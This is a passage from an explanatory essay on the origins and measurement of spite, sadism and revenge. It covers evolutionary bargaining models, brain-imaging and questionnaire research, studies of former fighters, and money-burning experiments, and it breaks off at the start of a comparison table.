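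The clarity of the evidence matters as well as the amount. Pardo (2017) reports in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that Dekel and his co-authors had shown that a signal which fully reveals an opponent's preferences can upset an otherwise stable population even if it arrives very rarely. Pardo shows that a signal containing almost no information has no such effect, however often it arrives. Someone may therefore benefit more from one public scene that leaves no doubt about their temper than from years of vague rumour.

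### Learning from conduct, and faking

A rival may not need to know a firm's motives. Suppose the two firms compete every month and firm 2 chooses its best response to what firm 1 produced last time. Firm 1 raises its output from 4 to 5, firm 2 cuts its output to 3.5, and within a few months their outputs are very close to 5.1 and 3.4. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel use this kind of adjustment to defend their assumption that agents behave as if they knew each other's preferences.

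This defence is fair, but it weakens the case for spite in another way, because a patient selfish firm facing such a rival could produce 6 every month, wait for the rival to fall back to 3, and earn 18. Spite therefore helps firms that would otherwise look only one month ahead.

Selfish agents can also pretend to be spiteful. If a firm convinces its rival that its weight is 0.5, the rival will cut output to 3.4. The firm can then quietly produce 4.3, its most profitable response, and earn 18.4, which is 0.7 more than a truly spiteful firm earns. If firms lose nothing by pretending, rivals will learn to ignore displays of spite, and genuine spite will lose its advantage too.

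The effect survives if faking has serious enough drawbacks. The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions are partly honest signals because the body produces them automatically, as when someone blushes after lying. Somebody who could control such reactions might lie successfully but would also react more slowly to enemies and predators. *What to maximize if you must* shows that biased preferences survive in a model where larger lies carry larger penalties. The argument suits anger better than cold malice, which has no obvious involuntary sign. It is also one of the standard explanations for vengefulness, although people often take more revenge than deterrence would require.

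### Agents that can inspect each other

If agents could reliably read each other's preferences, as AI systems might by examining each other's code, they would no longer be uncertain about those preferences or able to fake their own. Macé and colleagues therefore think AI training is more likely to produce preferences about other agents' success when those agents' preferences are easier to observe. On the figures above, full inspection would raise the stable spite weight in the duopoly from zero back to a third.

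But firm 2 might prefer not to look. It earns 11.8 if it sees firm 1's spite and responds, but 12 if it is known to be unable to see the spite or has committed to producing 4 regardless. In those latter cases, firm 1's spite costs firm 1 money. The difference for firm 2 is small, but it means that an agent can lose by inspecting another.

Inspection also makes possible a type that can drive spite out. Suppose a newcomer enters a population with weights of 1/3 and behaves exactly like the others when it meets one of them, so it earns the same 13.5. When it meets another newcomer, both produce 3 and earn 18. The newcomers never do worse than the spiteful firms and sometimes do better, so they spread. Dekel and his co-authors prove that when preferences are fully visible and any preference is possible, only populations that earn the highest payoff available from playing alike can be stable.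 Their theorem covers games with a finite number of actions, but the same reasoning applies here. Bester and Güth's successors found spite to be stable because their agents each applied one fixed weight to every partner.

This depends on very good inspection. An impostor that passed for one of the newcomers could produce 4.5 while its partner produced 3, and earn 20.3.

If agents could also enforce contracts, moderately spiteful firms could agree to produce less without waiting for selection to replace them. Two firms with weights of 1/3 would both rather produce 3 each than 4.5 each, because each still values its own gain more than it resents an equal gain for its rival. They would have to negotiate the terms, however, and visible spite could pay in that negotiation too. Without a contract, a firm with a weight of 1/3 earns 17.3 when its rival is selfish, and the rival earns 13.0, so the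 spiteful firm can hold out for well over half of the 36 that they could earn together.

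## Why people take pleasure in revenge and cruelty

The evolutionary models explain how a taste for harming others could spread, but people who have it need not know or care why it did. Someone who accepts a loss to punish a cheat is usually angry rather than calculating. Why such a disposition evolved, what triggers it, and how acting on it feels are separate questions. Revenge, for example, may have evolved because it deterred attackers. A betrayal can trigger it, and the avenger may enjoy the offender's suffering even when there is nobody left to deter.

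### The satisfaction of revenge

In *Revenge*, Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019) review a growing body of research that finds a logic in vengeance, even though it looks socially destructive. People could follow that logic without understanding it because, as *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* points out, a feeling of reward gives them an incentive to punish even if they never work out the long-term costs and benefits.

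The best-known evidence is a Swiss brain-imaging study from 2004. An investor could give money to a partner. The experimenters multiplied it, and the partner could then return half or keep everything. Investors whose partners kept everything could punish them. According to APS Observer's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011), the researchers recorded these investors' brain activity for a minute while they considered punishment, and saw a rush of activity in the caudate nucleus, an area that processes rewards and also responds to cocaine and nicotine. Those with stronger activity there were willing to pay more to punish.

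The psychologist David Chester describes a similar result in *Do People Hurt Others Because It Feels Good?*, from the International Society for Research on Aggression. In a 2016 study, he and Nathan DeWall scanned people's brains while they retaliated against someone who had repeatedly provoked them. Greater aggression went with more activity in the reward circuitry, and people who inhibited this activity more were less aggressive.

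Neither scan shows that revenge is enjoyable. The caudate is part of the striatum, and *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* warns that activity there reflects the reinforcement of some behaviours over others, not necessarily pleasure. A person can want revenge badly and get little pleasure from it. The reward finding may also be less general than it looks. *A meta‐analysis on shared and distinct neural correlates of the decision‐making* (Boccadoro, Wagels and colleagues, 2021) pooled 43 imaging studies of punishment with 1,351 participants and does not single out the striatum as a main area. However, only 9 of its 31 experiments on costly punishment compared rejecting an offer with accepting it. Most compared unfair offers with fair ones, so the analysis is a weak test of whether punishing feels good.

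*Toward an Integrative Approach to the Study of Positive-Affect-Related Aggression* (Quansah and Gagnon, 2023) reviews experiments in which students were rejected in a virtual ball game and could then take it out on a voodoo doll. Those who did so reported a better mood afterwards. In another experiment, when angry participants won the chance to blast an insulting opponent with noise, they reported more excitement and their brains showed a larger electrical response to winning. But the improvement in mood seems to depend on how firmly people already believe that aggression will make them feel better, so the expectation may be partly self-fulfilling.

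### Sadism, and how it feels afterwards

Unlike revenge, sadistic cruelty does not require a grievance. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 participants in total. People who scored higher on sadism were more aggressive towards both those who had provoked them and innocent targets. The link held after the researchers controlled for general aggressiveness, impulsivity and other dark traits. More sadistic people also felt better while they were being aggressive, which accounted for much of the link between sadism and aggression.

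People's pleasure depended on whether they believed their target had suffered. This is hard to explain if they were only venting anger, but it fits the narrow definition of sadism, under which a sadist doesn't enjoy causing a loss the victim doesn't notice.

After the aggression, however, the mood of more sadistic people tended to worsen. A summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology compares this to a hangover and suggests that sadists might look for another victim to relieve the feeling, as a dependent drinker has another drink. This is plausible, but a bad mood after one attack doesn't show that the mood causes the next attack.

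If the pattern is general, the sadist in the earlier extortion examples may overestimate how good cruelty will make her feel. This doesn't make her threat less credible, because its credibility depends on how much she expects to enjoy the harm.

Sadism and revenge also overlap. Neuroscience News' *Sadism Leads Certain People to Seek Vengeance, Study Finds* reports that when Chester and DeWall compared the personality traits of people who seek revenge, sadistic impulses explained more of the variation than any other trait. These people also tended to plan their revenge. Some of them may use a grievance as an excuse to do something they would have enjoyed anyway.

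Schadenfreude is pleasure at someone else's misfortune, whoever caused it. Most people know the pleasure of watching the police stop a driver who has just cut them off. Schadenfreude is weak evidence of spite, because someone can enjoy a rival's bad luck without being willing to pay anything to cause it. Some examples may not involve ill will. Quansah and Gagnon mention a boxing fan who is thrilled when his favourite knocks out an opponent, but the fan may just be glad that his favourite won.

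### Nell's predation hypothesis

*Cruelty's rewards* (Nell, 2006) traces the pleasure people take in cruelty back to animals that hunted for food. Hunting is hard, dangerous and usually unsuccessful. Wolves observed on an island in Lake Superior killed a moose in only 6 of 131 hunts. Individual hunters among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, fail on 97% of days. To keep trying, an animal would have needed some reward from the chase and the kill as well as from the meal.

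Nell thinks the struggles, cries and blood of prey became rewarding to predators because food often followed them. He calls these signals the "pain-blood-death" complex and argues that humans inherited the response to them. Cruelty came later, in his view, because it requires understanding that the victim suffers. He dates it to *Homo erectus*, about 1.5 million years ago. From then on, people could use pain to punish others and gain power over them.

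His best evidence comes from electrical stimulation of mammals' brains. At some sites the current triggers quiet, stalking attacks, and animals will work to stimulate those sites again. At others it triggers rage, and most animals soon learn to switch the current off. Predation therefore seems to feel good to a predator in a way that anger does not.

The journal published the article with commentaries by other researchers, many of them critical. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that enjoying a hunt is different from enjoying the prey's suffering, citing a television character who loved shooting birds but could not bear to see them die. Another commentator, Schuster, pointed out that in the laboratory, signals for food quickly lose their power once the food stops coming. Because torturers do not eat their victims, Nell's account has a serious gap in explaining why the screams would still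 be rewarding.

The psychologist Albert Bandura cited experiments that varied how much victims appeared to suffer. Signs of pain usually made people less aggressive, which is the opposite of what a predator's reward system should produce. This is consistent with Chester's results if most people recoil from suffering while a minority enjoy it. Bandura also mentioned a study in which depictions of a rape victim's pain aroused rapists but put other men off.

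In his reply, Nell accepted that aggression within the species had also contributed to cruelty. He defended his heavy use of historical anecdotes as a way of generating hypotheses for others to test.

### Dominance and hostile groups

Michael Potegal, another commentator, thinks cruelty comes mainly from fights over rank. These fights are far more widespread than predation, since plant-eaters have them too. Animals also find winning rewarding, and mice will press bars for the chance of a successful fight. A winner who enjoys seeing a rival submit can use cruelty to produce stronger signs of submission. Cruelty can also impress onlookers. Nell cites a Glasgow gang member who slashed a boy in the first local gang fight to involve a knife, and whose own gang idolized him within days.

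Dominance explains a beating better than it explains tormenting someone who has already given in, because submission normally ends a fight. Aggressive rats usually ease off when an opponent shows fear, but not after damage to a particular part of the brain.

Learning may partly explain why people enjoy cruelty. Katy Tapper imagines a boy, Peter, who hits John until he cries and hands over his toys. If this happens often enough, Peter may come to enjoy the crying itself and hit John even when there are no toys to gain.

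Pleasure in cruelty may also come from hostility to other groups. Malcolm Potts points to raids in which male chimpanzees kill isolated members of neighbouring troops and so gain territory. He argues that an intelligent, social animal could do this only if it could stop seeing its victims as its own kind, and that human cruelty reflects the same ability. Dehumanising an enemy removes a reason for restraint, but it does not explain why people enjoy cruelty. It is also hard to reconcile with sadism, because a sadist has to recognise that the victim can suffer.

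Some of the pleasure in group violence may come from its benefits to a person's own side. Quansah and Gagnon describe brawls between rival factions in nineteenth-century Ireland, which whole families joined enthusiastically. Taking part showed loyalty, strengthened bonds and could raise the group's standing. Someone could enjoy these benefits without caring whether the other side was in pain.

### Fighters who come to enjoy violence

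Researchers use the term appetitive aggression for violence that people find exciting or rewarding in itself. Köbach, Schaal and Elbert (2015), in *Combat high or traumatic stress*, studied 213 former fighters who were leaving armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The 95 whom they interviewed during a period of intense conflict in 2013 answered detailed questions about enjoying violence:

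| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Beating a strong opponent was more pleasurable than beating a weak one | 73.7% |
| It was exciting to make an opponent really suffer | 48.4% |
| Seeing the victim's blood made fighting more enjoyable | 29.5% |
| They had harmed others just because they wanted to | 9.5% |

Having mutilated someone was the best single predictor of a high score. Köbach and colleagues connect this with hunting, because mutilation involves blood, screams and a suffering victim. But the most popular answer fits that interpretation poorly, because a hunter who wants meat should prefer weak prey, while someone who wants status gains more from beating a strong rival. Potegal mentions that male rats also prefer access to a highly aggressive opponent over a submissive one.

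Among Congolese fighters, the number of kinds of violence they had committed predicted their appetite for violence far better than what they had seen or suffered. *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress* replicated the work with former fighters in Burundi. Committing violence may create a taste for it, or people who already have the taste may commit more. In *Growing up in armed groups*, former child soldiers said that violence frightened them at first and became exciting with repetition, which supports the first explanation. Armed groups had forced about two-thirds of the Congolese fighters to join at least once, which also supports it.

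Still, Köbach and colleagues interviewed each person only once and relied on memory. Their sample may also understate how much fighters enjoyed violence, because those who enjoyed it most may never have come to the demobilisation camp.

Nell expected cruelty to be much stronger in men because men did most of the hunting. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders*, a study of German veterans of the Second World War, likewise calls the lust to kill a biological predisposition of men. But *Succumbing to the Call of Violence* cites more recent studies that found similar levels of it in women and men who had been involved in conflicts. If those findings are right, experience of violence matters more than the hunting hypothesis implies.

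### Genes and childhood

The genetic evidence for sadism is indirect. Nell cites research showing that criminality and sociopathy are substantially heritable, and suggests that a common factor may also underlie active sadism. That is possible, but most crime doesn't involve enjoying other people's pain, so the heritability of crime doesn't show how heritable sadism is.

Much of the evidence about childhood comes from clinical observation. The child psychiatrist Sebastian Kraemer notes that toddlers readily hurt siblings, friends and pets, and that cruelty is more evident in children whom adults have treated harshly. Some of this cruelty may come from curiosity about how the victim will react. Potegal cites a finding that children with insecure attachments to their carers seem to take particular pleasure in hurting others. Neither observation proves that bad treatment causes sadism, since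 children may also inherit a tendency to cruelty from harsh parents.

Adolescence may matter as well. In *Sensitive Periods for Developing a Robust Trait of Appetitive Aggression*, Köbach and Elbert (2015) found that recruitment at 16 or 17 predicted a stronger appetite for violence among the same 95 Congolese fighters. The number of violent acts committed was again the more important predictor.

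### Does cruelty fade when threat and scarcity end?

The accounts differ on whether cruelty is an adaptation, a trait that spread because it helped people survive or reproduce, or a by-product of such a trait. They rarely include explicit predictions for times of peace and plenty, so the table gives what each account seems to imply.

| Source of cruelty | Adaptation or by-product | When threat and scarcity end |
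|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Adaptation, if it evolved to deter attackers | Provocations become rarer, but the capacity remains |
| Predation | By-product of hunting that later helped people gain power | Cruel acts may become rare, but the fascination persists |
| Dominance | Extreme form of an adaptation for winning rank | Persists wherever cruelty still brings status |
| Hostility to outgroups | Adaptation for killing rivals | Lies dormant until people see another group as an enemy |
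| Learned association | By-product of ordinary learning | Fades once cruelty stops paying |
| Appetitive aggression | Possibly an adaptation to violent surroundings | Rare in people who never fight, but may last in those who have |

Whole societies can become peaceful quickly. Bandura gives the example of Sweden, where people exhausted by a long war with Russia forced through a constitutional change that stopped kings from starting wars. This shows that institutions can change behaviour, but it is little evidence of what individuals would still enjoy. Nell sees violent entertainment as a sign that people still take pleasure in cruelty. Bandura replies that a study of American television found almost no correlation (0.05) between how violent a programme was and how many people watched it.

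People who have fought may keep an appetite for violence. *Succumbing to the Call of Violence* notes that combatants in several parts of the world have reported this appetite years after their wars officially ended. However, veterans who remember enjoying violence may not want more of it, and those who keep fighting may have other reasons. *When reintegration fails* attributes the continuing violence of former fighters in eastern Congo to the stigma they face at home.

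Therapists have tried to treat the appetite for violence directly by having offenders recount their violent acts as well as their traumas. Köbach and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which this therapy reduced former child soldiers' trauma symptoms and weakened their attachment to military life. In another trial, with former street children in Burundi, it reduced the number of crimes they committed. Both results are useful, but people can commit fewer crimes and still find violence exciting.

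## Measuring sadism and spitefulness in individuals

Psychologists mostly measure sadism and spitefulness by asking people directly, using scored questionnaires, because conduct alone does not show whether someone enjoys cruelty. These questionnaires work fairly well for comparing people who have no reason to lie, but much less well for finding the few who would do serious harm, especially if those people know what the test is for.

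### How a trait scale works

Marcus and colleagues began their Spitefulness Scale by writing 31 statements about harming somebody at some loss to oneself. They had 946 students rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To find the statements that best separated spiteful people from others, they estimated how sharply agreement with each one rose with a person's overall spitefulness. They kept the best 17 and then tested the scale on 297 adults recruited online.

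Choosing statements this way can have odd results. One of the 14 rejected statements was close to a definition of spite, since it was about whether people could remember deliberately hurting someone while knowing that they would hurt themselves too. Two of the 17 statements that were kept are about accepting some suffering so that others get the punishment they deserve, so they would also pick up vengefulness or retributivism.

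Reliability is consistency. A reliable scale gives a person similar scores a few weeks apart, and its statements tend to rise and fall together. The usual measure of the second property is Cronbach's alpha, which has nothing to do with the spite weight α. For k statements with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten statements with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 4/4.6, or 0.87. Researchers often treat 0.7 as a rough minimum. A high alpha can be misleading, because ten nearly identical questions also produce one.

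A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. It can be reliable without being valid, like a clock that is always ten minutes fast. A valid sadism scale should correlate with other measures of sadism and not with unrelated traits. It should also predict cruel behaviour, preferably better than existing scales do.

### Four questionnaires

The oldest of the main sadism questionnaires is the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, from 2011. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, used it in the first of their two experiments. Buckels and Paulhus later wrote the Comprehensive Assessment of Sadistic Tendencies (CAST), which covers physical cruelty, verbal cruelty and the enjoyment of violent media. Plouffe, Smith and Saklofske (2019), in *A Psychometric Investigation of the Assessment of Sadistic Personality*, gave the CAST and a shorter questionnaire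 of their own to 638 Canadian students.

| Scale | Statements | Sample statement, paraphrased | Cronbach's alpha | What higher scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Sadistic Impulse Scale | 10 | I find it exciting to hurt people | 0.87 | Choosing to kill bugs |
| CAST | 18 | I was mean to people at school on purpose | 0.82 to 0.83 for each part | Online trolling |
| Assessment of Sadistic Personality | 9 | I have mocked people to show them I was in charge | 0.87 | Approval of dangerous groups |
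| Spitefulness Scale | 17 | I would take one punch if someone I dislike got two | 0.94 | Aggression and callousness on other questionnaires |

The 0.94 is not comparable with the other figures, because Marcus and colleagues used a version of alpha for ranked answers that tends to be higher. Reliability also varies with the sample and the translation. The CAST had an alpha of 0.84 in *CAST auf Deutsch* but 0.75 in another German translation, made for *Troll story*, a study of online trolling.

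The CAST has had the broadest testing. In her 2018 thesis, *The psychology of everyday sadism*, Buckels gave it to 5,553 students and other adults. In further samples, people with higher scores did more online trolling, underestimated other people's suffering and played down their own blame for harm. Their good mood statistically explained why they underestimated suffering, so perhaps people who are enjoying themselves find it easy to believe that they have done little damage.

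Enjoying violent media seems to differ from enjoying real cruelty. *A Test of Three Sadism Measures* gave 443 adults the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, the Assessment of Sadistic Personality and a third questionnaire that separates direct from vicarious sadism. The measures of direct sadism helped predict approval of dangerous social groups, even after the researchers accounted for other dark traits, but the measure of vicarious sadism did not.

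Some statements on sadism questionnaires measure other traits. In *Sadism*, Foulkes objects to a statement on the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale about getting angry enough to want to hurt people, which is closer to a bad temper. She also thinks the part of the Assessment of Sadistic Personality about lacking empathy describes psychopathy rather than sadism.

The Spitefulness Scale comes closest to measuring the spite weight in the bargaining models. One of its items is a statement that the respondent would take a punch if it meant that an enemy got two. If a punch is equally bad for everyone, a person who would do this has a spite weight above 0.5, at least towards that enemy. Marcus and colleagues estimate that students are more likely than not to agree with the statement only if they are at least about 1.6 standard deviations above average in spitefulness, which is roughly the top 5%. But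 these answers are self-reports about a hypothetical choice. The scale correlated with aggression at 0.52 among the students and 0.58 among the online adults, but the aggression scores also came from a questionnaire filled in by the same people.

### Killing bugs and blasting strangers

Buckels and colleagues wanted to know whether sadism scores predict what people do. They told psychology students that their first experiment was about tolerance for challenging jobs, and offered them four. The 71 students with usable data chose as follows:

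| Job | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Kill bugs | 26.8% |
| Help the experimenter kill bugs | 26.8% |
| Clean dirty toilets | 33.8% |
| Endure the pain of ice water | 12.7% |

Participants in the bug-killing task sat at a modified coffee grinder with three live pill bugs, in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They were told to drop each bug in, force down the lid and grind it up. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades and unharmed.

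With controls for the other dark traits, gender and fear of bugs, each additional standard deviation of sadism roughly doubled the odds of a crueller choice (p = 0.036). Without the controls for gender and fear, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). Sadism scores were unrelated to sensitivity to disgust, so being less easily disgusted does not seem to explain the choice.

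Among the more sadistic students, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did not, while the less sadistic reported similar pleasure whether or not they killed bugs. Students who killed more bugs also reported more pleasure. Killing more may have given them more pleasure, or those who enjoyed it may have carried on for longer. The later finding that sadistic people's mood worsens after aggression suggests that any pleasure is brief.

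Killing a bug is weak evidence about cruelty to people. Over half of the students chose one of the two bug jobs, and the alternatives were unpleasant. How people feel about bugs matters too. The review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* mentions an experiment in which people who saw themselves as more similar to bugs killed fewer of them.

In the second experiment, another 71 students played eight rounds of a reaction game against a fictitious human opponent. Before each round, both sides chose how loud a blast of noise the loser would hear, from zero to 90 decibels, and the winner could deliver it for up to five seconds. The opponent always chose zero, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. Every student won six rounds.

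For 32 of the students, blasting the opponent took no effort. The other 39 first had to count how often a letter appeared in a few paragraphs of nonsense text, but they could skip both the counting and the blast. A test of spite requires that harming someone also burdens the person who does it, and the counting added that burden. The table gives the correlation of each trait with aggression, controlling for gender.

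| Trait | Strength of blasts when they took no work | Number of times students worked to deliver a blast |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Psychopathy | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Narcissism | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.12 | 0.04 |

When blasting an opponent with noise was easy, sadism and psychopathy each predicted it independently of the other traits. When blasting took work, Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists were willing to do it. This second result is the most interesting for bargaining, but it has the weakest support. With all the traits in one analysis, the effect of sadism had a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reported degrees of freedom suggest that this analysis included only about 27 students. The seven statements that measured sadism also had a reliability (alpha) of only 0.61.

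Later experiments used other tasks to test whether sadistic people attack innocent targets. The larger studies by Chester, DeWall and Enjaian are much stronger evidence that they do. Lasko (2021), in *Articulating the Heart of Darkness*, got a different result. She combined the main sadism questionnaires, found four underlying factors, and gave people an online task in which they could steal points from an opponent. None of the four predicted aggression overall, though the effect of one depended on the experimental condition. Two aspects of psychopathy, egocentricity and antisocial tendencies, did predict it.

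### The dark tetrad and a common core

Psychologists had long studied psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism together as the "dark triad". Buckels and colleagues supported adding sadism to make a "dark tetrad", because they found that it predicted cruelty that the other three traits did not. Researchers now often measure all four traits with the Short Dark Tetrad, which has seven statements per trait.

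The psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler argue that such traits are variations on a single disposition, which they call D. People high in D pursue their own ends at other people's expense and hold beliefs that seem to justify it. D resembles general intelligence, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The three researchers analysed nine traits, including sadism and spitefulness, with a statistical model in which each questionnaire answer reflects both a general factor and a narrower one. They found a general factor behind all nine.

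*Revisiting the structure of the Short Dark Tetrad* used the same kind of model on answers from 64,567 people. It also found a general factor, along with separate factors for narcissism and sadism, but psychopathy and Machiavellianism merged into one. On this evidence, the tetrad contains three distinct traits, including sadism.

Although D may predict well who will harm others, it is a poor guide to how they will bargain, because people can score high for different reasons. Some hardly notice the harm they do, some notice and don't care, and some enjoy it. Only those who enjoy it have a positive spite weight and may keep harming others when they no longer gain from it.

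### Does sadism add anything to psychopathy?

Critics suspect that sadism scales mostly measure psychopathy again. In Plouffe and colleagues' sample the two correlated at 0.66. Unreliable scales make correlations look weaker than they are, and the standard correction divides by the square root of the product of the two alphas:

0.66 / √(0.87 × 0.75) = 0.82

If the correction is right, people rank very similarly on the two traits. But the questionnaires exaggerate the overlap. Plouffe and colleagues point out that their psychopathy scale includes a statement about being mean to others, which sounds more like sadism. Foulkes cites studies with lower correlations, of about 0.3 to 0.6, between sadism and the dark triad, and considers sadism distinct enough to deserve its own name.

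Another test is whether a sadism score improves predictions when researchers already know a person's psychopathy score. *A systematic comparison of three sadism measures*, by Min, Pavisic and colleagues, found that among 379 online workers, sadism predicted rudeness, mistreatment of colleagues and cyberbullying even after accounting for the dark triad, which includes psychopathy. Lasko's results are mixed. Her four sadism factors were statistically separate from psychopathy but did worse at predicting aggression.

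A sadism score probably adds information beyond a psychopathy score, though not in every task. A person who steals points may only want to come out ahead, and psychopathy scores cover that motive well enough. Sadism scores should be most useful where harming someone brings no other benefit, but few experiments have isolated that case.

### Lies, samples and cut-offs

Anyone filling in a questionnaire on sadism or spitefulness can see which answers make them look cruel. Foulkes notes that researchers do not trust sexual offenders to report sadistic fantasies, because most are unwilling to admit them. A candidate for a powerful job has a similar reason to lie. Anonymous volunteers have less reason, but some will still give respectable answers out of embarrassment, and a few may claim to enjoy cruelty as a joke. Online surveys often check whether people are reading the questions, for example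 with an instruction to select "strongly agree", which *On the (number of) aversive traits* used in a German panel, but these checks don't detect lying.

Scale designers often include statements that lower the score when someone agrees with them, so that people who agree with everything do not get a high score. These statements have worked poorly on scales of spitefulness and sadism. Marcus and colleagues started with ten such statements and kept two. On the Assessment of Sadistic Personality, the statement about never hurting anyone on purpose was only weakly related to the rest of the scale.

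Most of the samples were chosen for convenience and are not representative. Nearly three-quarters of the students in the bug experiment were women, as were about 79% of the students who rated the spite statements. Young people and men scored higher on spitefulness. Plouffe and colleagues found that men and women with the same underlying level of sadism may score differently on some statements, so using a single threshold for both could be unfair.

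The everyday scales have no established threshold, and a "high" score can be quite low. Buckels and colleagues, like many researchers, use one standard deviation above average to represent high sadism. On the Assessment of Sadistic Personality, a student at that level would average about 2.6 out of 5 per statement, which leans slightly toward disagreement. Such people may be more willing than others to mock someone, but that is very far from being willing to torture someone, and we can't learn from noise-blast studies of students how many of them would go further.

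Thresholds are even harder to set when a trait is rare. Suppose that one person in a hundred would sacrifice a lot to cause great suffering, and that a test catches 90% of these dangerous people while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it flags nine of the 10 who are dangerous and about 50 others. If most of the dangerous people lie and the test catches only 20% of them, it flags two of them and still flags about 50 others.

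Forensic psychologists have avoided some of these problems by scoring crimes instead of people's answers. *Assessing Sexual Sadism in Sexual Homicide Offenders* describes the Sexual Sadism Scale, which lists 11 kinds of behaviour at a crime scene and treats four or more as a sign of sadism. The scale depends less on what offenders admit, but it can only be used on people who have committed a crime, and anger can lead to the same behaviour. Foulkes also cites a meta-analysis in which neither a diagnosis of sexual sadism nor sadistic behaviour raised the risk of reoffending.

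### Measures that are harder to fake

Selfish people can gain from seeming spiteful, so a measure for use in negotiations would have to detect both people who exaggerate their spite and people who hide it, whereas a measure for job applicants mainly has to detect people pretending to be kind.

In the bug experiment, Buckels and colleagues partly addressed people's wish to look good by offering only unpleasant jobs. Most people would have taken a pleasant job, and that choice would have shown only that they wanted to look good. When every option is unattractive, people can more easily excuse a cruel choice, so they are more likely to choose honestly. Questionnaires can do something similar by making people choose between equally unflattering statements. However, these methods depend on people not knowing the purpose of the test, since anyone who has read about the bug experiment can choose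 to clean toilets instead of killing bugs.

Bodily reactions are harder to control. Most people startle more strongly at a sudden noise while looking at an unpleasant picture. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* reports two studies in which more sadistic people had a weaker startle reflex, and unpleasant pictures strengthened it less. In one study, sadism predicted the reflex even after accounting for the other dark tetrad traits. But the pictures also had less effect on more psychopathic people, and a person can be unmoved by a horrible picture without enjoying it. The finding is also a difference between averages, which is not enough to identify a sadistic individual.

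A brain scan might come closer to detecting pleasure. Foulkes suggests testing whether sadistic people's reward systems respond to others' pain, and whether the response matches the enjoyment they report. The imaging study she describes had only 15 participants, all sexual offenders. The eight with high sadism scores had more activity in the amygdala, a region involved in arousal, when they saw people in pain. But arousal isn't necessarily pleasure, and a scan during a staged test may reveal little about someone who enjoys hurting only people he hates.

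A person would have less control over other people's reports about him than over his own answers. In a part of Buckels's thesis with 412 participants, sadistic people formed inaccurate, negative impressions of others, and others formed similar impressions of them. So strangers seem to notice something, though they may dislike a person without recognising that he is a sadist. Former colleagues and partners know more, but they may be afraid to speak or may hold grudges.

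Researchers still rely heavily on questionnaires, even to check other questionnaires. For example, they compared the sadism score from the Polish version of the *Short Dark Tetrad* with the CAST. Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2025) found that a self-centred view of fairness may partly explain the link between spite and envy. This is a useful clue to motive, but it doesn't help detect people who lie in their answers.

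A better test would give people a real opportunity to give something up in order to harm someone, when they believed that nobody could trace the choice to them. It would also offer them the same money or status without the harm, because someone who is ruthless only for personal gain would take that offer and a sadist might not. The test would measure only people's willingness to do small harms, since no ethical experiment can offer large ones. To study worse harms, researchers have to rely on accounts of what people have already done, ideally from several independent witnesses.

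## Experiments in which people pay to destroy others' money

Since the late 1990s, economists have come close to such a test in experiments that give people money and let them destroy someone else's, usually at a cost to themselves. The sums are small, but participants can express any ill will only by acting on it.

### Burning money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, divided 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four and put screens between them. Each group began with a betting game. The two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet received extra money, and everyone knew why. These two began the next stage with about £11 each on average, and the other two with about £6. All four could then see what everyone had, and could pay to destroy, or "burn", some of the other players' money. Burning £1 cost 2p, 5p, 10p or 25p, depending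 on the session. Burning earned a player nothing, and victims did not learn who had done it.

In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, 62.5% of players burned somebody's money, and the average player lost nearly half of her earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25p to stop almost all burning. The price had no clear effect on whether people burned money, but the 25p price reduced the average amount they burned from £5.64 at the lower prices to £3.15.

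A choice like this sets a lower limit on the spite weight. As with Alice's button in the extortion example, paying c to remove d from another player is worthwhile only if

α ≥ c/d

A player who paid 25p to burn each pound of someone else's money therefore had a spite weight of at least 0.25, while one who paid 2p may have had a weight of only 0.02. A player who refused to pay 25p had a weight of at most 0.25.

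These limits hold only if the formula describes the players, which it does rather badly. Under the formula, a player whose fixed weight is above the price should burn everything within reach. Those who burned destroyed a little under £8 on average, out of the roughly £25 that the other three players held, though they may have expected others to burn the rest. The experimenters also raised any negative final balance to zero, so a player who expected to lose everything could burn for free. However, burners whose balances fell below zero had burned only slightly more than other burners.

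The players also had mixed motives. Those who had received no gift burned undeserved money much more heavily than money won by betting. Some of the favoured players seem to have expected this and retaliated in advance. One, sure the others would attack, wrote, "So I fried them first." A weight of 0.25 in this game may therefore apply to the losses of particular people, such as the undeservedly rich or a likely attacker, rather than to those of strangers in general.

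### Open and hidden destruction

Abbink and Sadrieh (*The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, 2008) tried to remove these other motives with their joy-of-destruction game. Forty students rated magazine advertisements for pay, in anonymous pairs whose members could expect to earn the same. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's pay for free. In the open version, students saw exactly how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, up to €1.60 was also destroyed at random, so they usually could not tell how much of the damage was deliberate.

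In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) gave two players equal amounts of money and let them pay to destroy each other's. They played only once. Destroying five units cost one, according to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these experiments by Jeon and Mago (2026).

| Experiment | Price of destroying one unit | Could the victim tell? | How often people destroyed |
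|---|---|---|---|
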